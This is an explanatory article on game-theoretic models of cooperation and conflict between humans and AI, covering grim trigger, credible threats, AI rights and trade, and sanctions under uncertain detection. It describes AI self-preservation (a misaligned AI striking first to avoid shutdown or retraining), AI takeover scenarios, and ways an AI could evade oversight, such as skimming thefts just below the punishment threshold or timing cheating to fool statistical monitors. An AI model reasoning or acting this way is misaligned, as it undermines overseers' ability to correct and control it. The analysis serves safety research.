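# Repeated-Game Models of AI Cooperation, Defection and Human Sanctions

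## What is a repeated game between humans and an AI?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players play again and again with some knowledge of earlier rounds, so they can reward or punish each other for past conduct. Economists use repeated games as their basic model of long-run relationships, such as those between firms that collude on prices or between a company and its suppliers. A few researchers have now applied these models to humans and AI, asking whether an AI that cares nothing for people and could profit by taking from them might still have reason not to.

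*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a game with two players. The first is a misaligned AI, meaning one that gives no weight to human welfare, though it need not be hostile. In Thompson's example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. The second player is humanity, treated as a single decision-maker. This is a large simplification, since governments and firms may well disagree about whether a punishment is worth carrying out.

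The AI usually moves first. It can pay for the zinc, take a limited share without paying, or take everything. Humans see what it did and then do nothing, punish the AI at some loss to themselves (for example, with fines or caps on its electricity and computing power), or move their production out of its reach. Some versions of the game have fewer moves. In Thompson's single-round benchmark, the AI can only trade or steal, and humans can only ignore a theft or punish it. The repeated game adds the options of taking a limited share and moving production.

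Each combination of moves gives each player a payoff, a number for how well the outcome serves that player's goal. Often a model specifies only the order of the payoffs. For example, the AI does best when it steals and goes unpunished, less well when it trades, and worst when it steals and humans punish it. This order is enough to predict which of two guaranteed outcomes a player would pick, but not to measure how much better one is than the other. It also can't be used to compare players, so it doesn't imply that the AI gains more from a theft than humans lose. The order is itself an assumption. Thompson ranks theft above trade because a thief avoids the market price, and a reader who doubts that ranking has reason to doubt the conclusions that depend on it.

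### Why a single round ends in defection

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of self-interest preventing cooperation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a laboratory experiment in which people played against the chatbot GPT-5.2. The human's payoff comes first in each cell.

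| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Human defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the human expects the AI to cooperate, the human gets 30 by cooperating and 37 by defecting. If the human expects the AI to defect, the human gets 0 by cooperating and 17 by defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

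Players who move in turn still fail to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces this variant to David Hume, who imagined two neighbours who need each other's help with the harvest at different times. Whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, since a payoff of 37 is better than 30. The other foresees this and offers no help, and both lose their crops. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction.

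Backward induction undoes cooperation when two players both know in advance how many times they will repeat the prisoner's dilemma. In the last of 100 rounds, there is no later play to influence, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom reason that far back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. Still, this argument is why models of long-run cooperation usually leave the end of the game open.

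### Grim trigger and the discount factor

When no round is known to be the last, a defector always has future payoffs to lose. How much they are worth today depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one point received next period. At δ = 0.8, 30 points next period are worth 24 now, and 30 points the period after that are worth 19.2. A stream of 1 point per period, starting now, is worth V = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Everything after the first term is δ times the whole series, so V = 1 + δV and V = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8, the stream is worth 5 points.

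Now let both players follow a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 30 in every period, worth

30/(1 − δ).

A player who defects earns 37 once. From then on the other side defects in every period, the best reply to defection is defection, and the payoff is 17 for ever. That is worth

37 + 17δ/(1 − δ).

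Cooperation is at least as good when

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

30 ≥ 37(1 − δ) + 17δ = 37 − 20δ,

so 20δ ≥ 7, and δ must be at least 7/20 = 0.35.

The threshold is the extra payoff from defecting now (37 − 30) divided by the difference between the defector's payoff in that round and in each round of punishment (37 − 17). Delaying defection does not change the calculation, because the remaining game is the same in every round before anyone has defected. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 150 and defection 105. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 37.5 and defection 41.25, so the player defects.

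The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 18 instead of 30, the four payoffs would rank the same, but the threshold would rise to (37 − 18)/(37 − 17) = 0.95.

When δ is high enough, neither player can gain by abandoning grim trigger while the other keeps to it. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. The concept may not fit AI systems, since language models do not calculate best replies exactly. But Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents which sample their actions from their beliefs about the others still come close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. The proof requires, among other things, that each agent starts by giving some weight to the strategies the others really follow, and that agents evaluate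 whole plans. Agents that only predict the others' next move and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

The discount factor can measure a player's impatience, i.e. how much less they care about later payoffs, or it can be the probability of another round. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, it was the 0.8 probability of another round, so the expected length was 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds.

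When patience and the chance of survival both matter, δ is their product. Take a player who values next period's payoff, if it arrives, at 0.9 of the same payoff today, in a relationship that survives each period with probability 0.8. Ten points next period are worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 today, and ten points two periods away are worth 10 × 0.72² ≈ 5.2. The player behaves exactly as if δ were 0.72, provided that the survival chance is constant and does not depend on how anyone plays, and that the player gets nothing after the relationship ends. Even a very patient player has a low δ if the relationship will probably end soon. With patience of 0.99 and a survival chance of 0.3, δ is 0.297, which is below 0.35.

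### Credible threats

Grim trigger relies on a threat, so it matters whether the player making the threat would carry it out. Robert Aumann's *War and Peace* (2005) gives an example that is closer to the human–AI case than the prisoner's dilemma, because one player divides a sum and the other can only accept or punish. Rowena can choose an even division, which gives her and Colin 10 each, or a greedy one, which gives her 100 and him 1. If Colin punishes, both get nothing.

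In a single round, Rowena is greedy and Colin accepts. Suppose the game repeats and Colin threatens to punish forever after one greedy division. The rule from the prisoner's dilemma gives a threshold of (100 − 10)/(100 − 0) = 0.9, so a patient Rowena divides evenly if she believes him. But she has reason to doubt him, because if she keeps being greedy, Colin gets 0 in each period by punishing and 1 by accepting, so he would rather accept.

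A credible threat is one that the threatener would still want to carry out when the time came. A subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1975, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point in the game, including points that play would never reach if everyone followed their strategies. Every threat in it is therefore credible. Unlike Colin's eternal punishment, grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard. Once both players are defecting for ever, a player who goes back to cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 17.

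Colin's threat can be made credible. As Aumann explains, Colin should punish only until greed has become unprofitable, and he should suffer if he fails to punish. With δ = 0.95, dividing evenly for ever is worth 10/0.05 = 200 to Rowena. If one greedy division brings thirteen periods of punishment and then a return to even division, greed is worth slightly less, 100 + 10 × 0.95¹⁴/0.05 ≈ 197.5. Twelve periods would be too few. When the punishment starts, sitting through the thirteen periods and then getting 10 in each later one is worth about 103 to Colin. If he instead backed down, and Rowena then divided greedily from then on and he accepted it, that would be worth only 1/0.05 = 20. So he punishes, and she has reason to believe that he will, because even division resumes after the punishment.

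All of this assumes that each side sees what the other did. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, lists sufficient information alongside patience and credible punishment as a requirement for cooperation, and shows that grim trigger performs badly without it. In his example, two partners earn 2 each when both work, but they observe only whether the joint result is good or bad. Bad results sometimes occur even when both work, so one eventually triggers permanent punishment, and the average payoff of very patient partners falls towards 0. A more tolerant trigger does better. If a good result follows joint effort 90% of the time and one-sided effort 50% of the time, the best payoff that partners who always act alike can sustain is 1.75. Once the partners are patient enough to cooperate, better information can raise that payoff but more patience cannot.

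### The folk theorem and its bad equilibria

A family of results called the folk theorem describes which outcomes repetition can sustain. If the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can deliver any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, provided each player gets more than it could secure for itself with all the others set against it. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* credits the foundational version to James Friedman in 1971. In that version, players punish a deviation by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the single round. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin allowed harsher punishments in 1986, which enlarged the set of outcomes that players can sustain.

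The theorem covers cooperation and many other outcomes, including bad ones. Anwar and Georgalos point out that mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are. Other games have stranger equilibria. Suppose Rowena and Colin divide evenly in two periods out of ten and destroy everything in the other eight. Each averages 2, a fifth of what they would get by dividing evenly every period. Rowena can guarantee herself only 0, since Colin can always punish her, and Colin can guarantee himself only 1. Both average more than they can guarantee themselves, so patient players can sustain this wasteful pattern as an equilibrium through the threat of a lower payoff for whoever deviates.

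Colin's power to punish makes this possible. Without it, Rowena could take 100 every time, and nobody could hold her to 2 or to an even division. Proving that restraint is *an* equilibrium between humans and an AI therefore does not show that they will reach it. Wolitzky remarks that analysts sometimes tacitly assume that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium whenever one exists. That assumption needs separate justification when one of the players is an AI.

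### The moves and payoffs in the AI game

The table lists the AI's three moves and the humans' three replies, with a letter for each payoff and a running example. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Player | Move or situation | Payoff per period | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Cooperation: pays for what it takes | E | 1 |
| AI | Partial defection: skims or taxes a limited share | K | 6 |
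| AI | Full defection: takes everything, unpunished | S | 10 |
| AI | Each period after a full defection | L | 2 |
| AI | Under sanction | −P | −2 |
| Humans | Inaction, when the AI trades | B | 3 |
| Humans | Inaction, when the AI skims or taxes | −h | −2 |
| Humans | Inaction, when the AI takes everything | −H | −5 |
| Humans | Sanction: pay to punish the AI | −C | −2 or −8 |
| Humans | Exit: each period after leaving | −f | −3 |

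L is lower than S because a robbed population leaves or produces less, so there is less to take. C has two values because much depends on whether humans lose less from punishing than from the theft itself (2 against 5) or more (8 against 5). The example keeps to the rankings that Thompson assumes, except that in his game with exit, the full ranking of the humans' payoffs holds only when C = 2.

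## Can repeated trade stop humans and AIs from attacking first?

In the models so far, humans only respond to what the AI does. But they may have reason to shut down a misaligned AI before it does anything, and an AI that expects this has reason to strike first. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law pushes both sides towards attacking first, and that letting AIs trade on their own account could prevent this. The *Virginia Law Review* published the article, which had circulated since 2024.

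### The game under present law

The players are humanity and an AI with roughly human-level abilities. Either might win a war between them. Each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack means any attempt to stop humans from pursuing their own goals. An attacker aims for permanent victory, because a damaged opponent could recover and strike back. The human payoff comes first in each cell.

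| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5000 rather than 3000 if the other side ignores, and 1000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1000 each.

The payoffs depend partly on law. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company loses any computing power the AI spends on its own goals. The company therefore has reason to replace the AI, and courts and police would side with the company if the AI resisted. The company benefits from a shutdown, but much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. An AI in this position already expects to be shut down, so threatening to punish bad behaviour does not deter it.

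### Why a right not to be harmed would not suffice

The law could forbid humans to delete or retrain an AI without need. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI obeys or attacks. Humans still control the AI's time, but if they exploit an AI that obeys, the penalty for mistreating it moves 1500 points from them to the AI. The AI now gets more by obeying than by attacking (1500 against 1000), and humans still get more by exploiting it than by ignoring it (3500 against 3000), so neither side gains by changing its move.

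This peace lasts only while humans keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it would get 5000 by attacking but only 3000 by obeying. Peace also depends on W, the payoff from a one-sided victory, and t, the transfer to the AI. The AI obeys only if t is above 1000, and humans prefer exploiting to ignoring only if W − t is above 3000. Both conditions can hold only if W is above 4000. In the article's example of W = 3999, no transfer can produce peace, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

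The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Humans lose a point for every point the right gives the AI, so they gain by withdrawing the right later. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a further reason to attack while they can still win.

### How trade changes the payoffs

A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Without enforcement, such a trade is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Honest trade gives each side 3, but cheating an honest partner gives the cheater 5 and the partner 0, so no trade takes place and each side gets 1. If the cheated side can sue, the cheater gets only 2, so both sides keep their word.

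The right to contract depends on two other rights. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate what the AI earned. Without the right to sue for damage, humans could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused. Foreign merchants could not recover the loans they had made to the accused and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

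Three points per trade is little next to the 5000 from victory. But trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5001. The matrix becomes:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Trade changes only the payoff for mutual peace, but that is enough to make attacking a side that is willing to trade worse than trading with it. Humans also have less reason to withdraw the rights that let AIs trade than to withdraw a bare right to protection, because humans gain from the trade too.

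An AI that owns property also has something humans can take from it. Courts could fine it or bar it from some markets, and match the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons and political influence. Because these offences might cause no immediate harm, they would set the penalty by how much the offence helped the AI escape control. This assumes that humans would carry out the penalties, which the next section examines.

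A government might be tempted to seize the same property or tax it away. Salib and Goldstein reply that few governments do this to foreign companies, even though they cannot vote, because ruinous taxes would destroy the trade that makes the companies worth having.

### How much trade is enough?

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that players value a distant trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only raise the number required, but in their example this is true only if the players are extremely patient. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3000, so no number of trades is enough.

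How demanding the 0.9994 threshold is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, it corresponds to an annual discount factor of 0.9994³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.80, which many players would meet, but almost none would meet it if they traded once a year. More valuable trade also lowers the threshold, to 1 − 300/5000 = 0.94 at 300 points per period. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so their conclusion may well hold even with discounting. But that depends on how large the gains from trade are compared with the gains from victory, which can't be determined from their numbers, since they describe these as schematic.

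The game must also have no known last round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but their appendix illustrates cooperation with a game of exactly three rounds. Each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so three trades earn 12, which is more than an attack earns. This result depends on the model setting the attacker's total at 10 regardless of what it earned earlier. If an AI that attacked in the third round could keep the 8 points from its first two trades, it would finish with 18. Both sides would then plan to attack in the last round and, by backward induction, would attack in the first.

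### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Even when trade is worth more than victory, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their remedy produces such a game, and argue that the high payoff from trade makes cooperation the rational choice.

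A short calculation shows how high that payoff must be. Let T be the value of long-run trade and q the probability, in one side's estimate, that the other will trade. Trading is worth qT. Attacking is worth

5000q + 1000(1 − q) = 1000 + 4000q.

Trading is therefore better when q is above 1000/(T − 4000). After 1,667 trades, when T is 5001, a side must be more than 99.9% sure that the other will trade. At T = 6000 it must be more than 50% sure, and at T = 9000 more than 20%. Salib and Goldstein appeal to risk dominance, which here favours the move a player would choose if the other side were equally likely to trade or attack. By that test, trade wins only when T is above 6000, so a player who is unsure of the other side would still attack if trade were worth only slightly more than victory.

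They argue that law can supply the missing confidence. Humans could grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still too weak to attack. This would be a costly signal to later AIs that humans intend to trade, since humans could instead force a weak AI to work for nothing.

The original game may not be a prisoner's dilemma either, because that requires victory to be worth more than peace, as it is in the first matrix (5000 against 3000). Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict and the hardest to escape. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, describe a rival model by Totschnig (2025), in which each side could eliminate the other but both gain more from cooperation than from dominance. Totschnig concludes that humanity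 should surrender first if the AI is likely enough to have cooperative motives.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether humans should surrender. An AI with Totschnig's payoffs would leave a disarmed humanity in peace, while an AI with the payoffs in the first matrix would attack and collect 5000. Mossakowski and Grass reject surrender on different grounds, arguing that a game with one turn each is too simple because humans can show over time that they are willing to cooperate.

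Peace also requires both sides to prefer it to victory, so human dependence on AI does not prevent war unless the AI depends on humans as well. Suppose humans rely on the AI to run power grids and supply chains, so that defeating it would be worth only 2500 to them, less than the 3000 from peace. If victory is still worth 5000 to the AI, it attacks no matter what humans do. Humans foresee this and attack too, because they get 1000 if both sides attack and 0 if only the AI does.

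The payoffs also depend on who the human player is. A company that shut down its best AI might lose its market to a rival, which gives it a reason to hold back. But it would suffer only part of the harm from a war, so it may be more willing to risk one.

Extra moves can help if they protect a side that has not attacked. Suppose either side could prepare defences that left it with 1200 after an attack, instead of 0. Defending would then be a better reply to an attack than attacking back, which yields 1000, so mutual attack would no longer be an equilibrium. Peace would follow only if the defences also made attacking less rewarding than trade.

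### When one attack can win everything

Grim trigger works because the victim of a defection survives to punish it. In this game, a side that wins outright can't be punished in later rounds. The winner gives up only future trade with the loser, so an AI that could replace its human trading partners after a victory would lose very little.

Salib and Goldstein reply that the ability to win does not by itself make war worthwhile. In their example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the total from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. The same reasoning applies to a stronger AI, but the terms are worse for humans. If the AI would win nine times out of ten, it can expect 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the total from war, and humans can expect 8%. Both sides would then prefer a peaceful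 division that gives humans between 8% and 28%.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern people who would still have had to live alongside each other after a fight, whereas an AI that won outright would not have to live alongside humans.

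Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs so powerful that they could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves and would gain nothing from trading with it. Giving such an AI rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They expect few AIs to reach that level soon, partly because humans could threaten to destroy what the AI wanted, for example with an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover.

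An AI might also use its rights to grow rich enough to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein answer that war would almost certainly happen without rights, so at worst rights delay it, though they accept that a delayed war could be more destructive. This answer assumes that the original game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it was an assurance game, peace was possible without rights, and giving the AI a way to accumulate power could create a new danger.

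### Why bargaining might still fail

If war always destroys something, both sides should prefer some peaceful division to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein asks why humans and AIs might fail to agree on one. He applies a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states, and argues that two causes of war, poor information and promises that neither side can trust, are especially likely between humans and AIs.

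Poor information matters because each side's demands depend on its estimate of who would win. Suppose again that war destroys 20% of the total. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it will accept no less than 0.7 × 80 = 56% of the total. If humans think they have a 60% chance, they will accept no less than 48%. Together they demand 104%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, such a war would have no precedent, and humans and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently.

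Promises are hard to trust when one side is growing stronger. Suppose that the chances are even this year, but that from next year the AI would win nine times out of ten. Humans can fight now for an expected 40% of each year's output. If they wait, they can expect at most 28% from next year on, because the AI can insist on 72%. Even if the AI offers them everything this year, fighting now is better when

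40/(1 − δ_h) > 100 + 28δ_h/(1 − δ_h).

Multiplying by (1 − δ_h) gives 40 > 100 − 72δ_h, so humans attack if δ_h is above 60/72 ≈ 0.83. A promise by the AI not to use its future strength would prevent this war if humans believed it, but they would have no reason to.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it makes both sides richer. It can, if humans expect to get enough of the gains. Suppose trade raises later output from 100 to 150 and leaves the value of war unchanged. Humans could then receive up to 150 − 72 = 78 a year, well above the 40 from fighting now. But the AI could also hold them to just over 8, which is what fighting later would be worth to them, and humans who expect that would still do better by fighting now.

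Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may find it hard to limit a war once it starts. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare cities or civilians because both sides have them. An AI may have neither, so the two sides may have no obvious limit to agree on.

Besides private trade, he recommends better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on how fast those abilities grow, and AIs that analyse information in ways similar to humans. He also suggests giving AIs territory or a part in democratic institutions, whereas his article with Salib takes no firm position on political rights. Both works exclude AIs far stronger than humanity, which he compares to people stepping on anthills.

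## When will humans carry out a threat to punish an AI?

The fines and market bans that Salib and Goldstein propose restrain an AI only if it expects humans to impose them. Thompson isolates this condition in a single-round game in which the AI trades or steals, and humans then ignore or punish a theft. A sanction means taking back the stolen zinc and also punishing the AI. Thompson's examples of punishment include fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond, which is something valuable the AI handed over earlier to guarantee good behaviour.

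### A single encounter

The AI's payoffs rank S > E > −P (10, 1 and −2 in the running example). After a theft, humans lose H = 5 if they do nothing and C if they impose the sanction, where C is their loss after recovering the zinc.

Backward induction starts with the humans' choice, since they move last.

| | C = 2 | C = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' payoff if they sanction a theft | −2 | −8 |
| Humans' payoff if they do nothing | −5 | −5 |
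| Humans' choice after a theft | sanction | do nothing |
| AI's payoff from stealing | −2 | 10 |
| AI's payoff from trading | 1 | 1 |
| AI's choice | trade | steal |

Humans punish only if C is below H, and the AI trades only in that case. The punishment's severity, P, does not affect the humans' choice, so a harsh threat can fail where a mild one works. Suppose that cutting off the AI's computing power would cost humans 8, because many businesses rely on it, while fining the AI would cost them 2. The AI can ignore the first threat but not the second. If humans always catch the AI when it steals, they could deter it just by taking the zinc back, since it would then get 0 from stealing and 1 from trading.

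Thompson concludes that humans may be right to tolerate some harm from AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. This is reasonable for a theft of fixed size, which is the only kind in the model. But an AI that could choose how much to take would have reason to keep each theft just below what humans would lose by punishing it. In the running example, skimming reduces humans' payoff by 2 per period, so they gain nothing from a sanction that also reduces it by 2. They might tolerate each of these small thefts and lose a great deal in total.

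Thompson also argues that even a misaligned AI will respond to sanctions. An AI can achieve more of any goal by not wasting resources, and a credible sanction means that stealing zinc would use up more resources than getting it legally. He applies the same reasoning to fraud, blackmail and pollution.

In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of AI agents, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions but kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, not as a penalty. In Thompson's terms, −P was not below E for Anchor. Anchor was playing an assigned role, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an AI that pursues resources. But it shows that to deter an AI, a sanction must take away something the AI wants, and humans may not know what that is.

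### Punishing now to prevent later thefts

When C = 8, punishing a theft leaves humans 3 worse off than ignoring it, and nothing in a single encounter makes up for that loss. In a repeated game, the threat can become credible in the same way as Colin's, if humans suffer later for failing to punish. Thompson's repeated games concern AIs too strong to sanction, so the following extension is not his.

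Suppose that the AI trades as long as humans have punished every theft so far. If they ever let a theft pass, it steals in every later period and they never punish again. Humans who punish a theft lose C now and get B in every later period, which is worth

−C + δ_h B/(1 − δ_h).

Humans who let it pass lose H now and in every later period, which is worth

−H/(1 − δ_h).

Punishing is at least as good when

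−C + δ_h B/(1 − δ_h) ≥ −H/(1 − δ_h).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ_h) gives

−C(1 − δ_h) + δ_h B ≥ −H,

so δ_h(C + B) ≥ C − H, and

δ_h ≥ (C − H)/(C + B) = 3/11 ≈ 0.27.

At δ_h = 0.5, punishing the theft is worth −8 + 3 = −5 to humans and letting it pass is worth −10, so they punish. At δ_h = 0.2, punishing is worth −7.25 and letting it pass is worth −6.25, so they do nothing.

The other parts of the arrangement are credible too. An AI that steals while humans still punish gets −2 instead of 1 and then goes back to trading, so it loses by stealing however patient it is. Once humans have let a theft pass, the AI expects no more punishment and does better by stealing. This remains true if a robbed population produces less, because L = 2 is still more than the 1 from trade. Humans then have no reason to resume punishing, since they would lose 8 instead of 5 without changing what the AI does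 next.

Humans can have reason to punish a theft even if the AI would otherwise steal only once more. Suppose the AI responds to an unpunished theft by stealing again in the next period, which humans also let pass, and then returns to trade. Over the two periods, humans get −8 + 3δ_h if they punish the first theft and −5 − 5δ_h if they do not. They punish when 8δ_h ≥ 3, or δ_h ≥ 0.375.

Humans must be more patient to carry out a sanction that does them great harm. If C were 100, perhaps because the sanction meant switching off systems that run much of the economy, the threshold would be 95/103 ≈ 0.92. The relevant discount factor is the decision-maker's. A minister who expects to leave office within a year would suffer the political damage from the sanction and see little of the benefit.

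Since C is greater than H, there is also an equilibrium, however patient humans are, in which the AI steals in every period and humans never punish it. The AI steals because it expects humans to give in, and humans have no reason to punish it because they expect the thefts to continue whatever they do. Repetition makes the threat credible only if both sides expect a punishment to change what happens next.

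### Uncertain detection

So far, humans have seen every theft. Let r be the probability that they detect a theft and punish it. On average, stealing is then worth

(1 − r)S − rP = S − r(S + P).

The AI trades if this is no more than E, so deterrence requires

r ≥ (S − E)/(S + P) = 9/12 = 0.75.

At exactly 0.75, theft is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1, the same as trade.

Harsher punishment can compensate for poor detection. Raising P from 2 to 8 lowers the required r to 0.5, and raising P to 80 lowers it to 0.1. The economist Gary Becker introduced this approach to crime in 1968, modelling offenders as people who weigh their gain against the probability and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI training and shows that harsher penalties can also weaken the incentive to look for offences.

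Their model has two AIs. A solver answers questions and gains something from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. An auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, but pays for every audit and loses something by flagging a good answer. If the solver always behaved well, auditing would not pay, and if the auditor never audited, the solver would misbehave. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both act partly at random:

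audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / penalty,

rate of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The penalty appears only in the first formula, so doubling it halves the audit rate but doesn't change how often the solver misbehaves. That depends on the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well 9/12 = 75% of the time. Raising the loss for a false alarm to 8 lowers this to 50%. By the same reasoning, a government that threatened AIs with harsher penalties and then cut its inspections might see no fewer thefts.

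Training does not reliably settle into this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards during training. This reduced a small language model's hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. The penalties in their experiment were training signals that made a behaviour less likely. The result therefore does not show that an AI that has finished training would weigh up a threatened fine.

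Deterring an offence also requires less monitoring than stopping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to hold back AI development but might secretly cheat. In one example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring and w is the time available to catch the cheat. Reducing that chance from 68% to 5% means raising mw from about 0.39 to 3.0, which requires nearly eight times as much monitoring over the same time. Monitoring just sufficient to deter a calculating AI would offer little protection against one like Anchor.

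When the punishment is the end of cooperation and not a fine, missed offences raise the patience that deterrence requires. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, considers a trigger strategy in which a lone defection raises an alarm with probability ψ, and the first alarm ends cooperation for good. He proves that it sustains cooperation exactly when

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv,

where G is the immediate gain from defecting and v is the difference per round between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma that people played against GPT-5.2, G = 37 − 30 = 7 and v = 30 − 17 = 13, so δ must be at least 7/(7 + 13ψ). This gives the familiar 0.35 when detection is certain, 0.52 when players detect half of all defections, and 0.84 when they detect a tenth.

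### Delayed punishment

Humans may also discover a theft late, or take years to agree on a response. An AI that steals instead of trading gains S − E = 9 now. If the theft costs it D after n periods, that loss is worth δⁿD today, so deterrence requires

δⁿ ≥ (S − E)/D.

With D = 18, the right-hand side is 0.5. To be deterred, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 if the loss comes after one period, and at least 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.93 if it comes after ten. An AI with δ = 0.9 will not steal if it expects the loss within six periods (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), but it will steal if it expects the loss after seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). To deter it with a loss ten periods away, humans would have to raise D to 9/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 25.8. If D is below 9, the AI will steal however patient it is.

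A long delay also gives the AI time to spend what it took or move it out of reach, and humans might then be unable to impose a loss of 18. This favors the bonds on Thompson's list, because with a bond humans already hold what the AI stands to lose.

### False alarms

Humans can also punish an AI that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that they punish a theft with probability r and an honest trade with probability f. Trading is then worth

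(1 − f)E − fP = 1 − 3f,

and stealing is worth 10 − 12r as before. The AI trades when r ≥ 0.75 + 0.25f. If humans wrongly punish a fifth of honest trades, they must catch 80% of thefts instead of 75%, because good conduct now protects the AI less.

Under grim trigger, as in Wolitzky's example of the two partners, such a mistake eventually ends cooperation for good. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per period, this takes 100 periods on average. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single alarm with a statistical test. In its game, players agree to choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities, and they see each other's actions but not the probabilities the others actually use. For example, an AI might agree to draw extra power in one hour out of ten, chosen at random. A single hour of heavy use would not show cheating, but thirty such hours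 in a hundred would be strong evidence of it. Players cooperate until the evidence passes a set threshold and then punish for ever.

Capitaine and colleagues design two tests. One checks the evidence continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts. But it assumes a cheat deviates in the same way in every round. An AI that understood the test could behave well for a long time and steal when its record was at its best. The other judges each block of rounds separately. It handles any pattern of cheating, and players would want to carry out its threats in almost every situation likely to arise. However, it sets no overall limit on false punishments.

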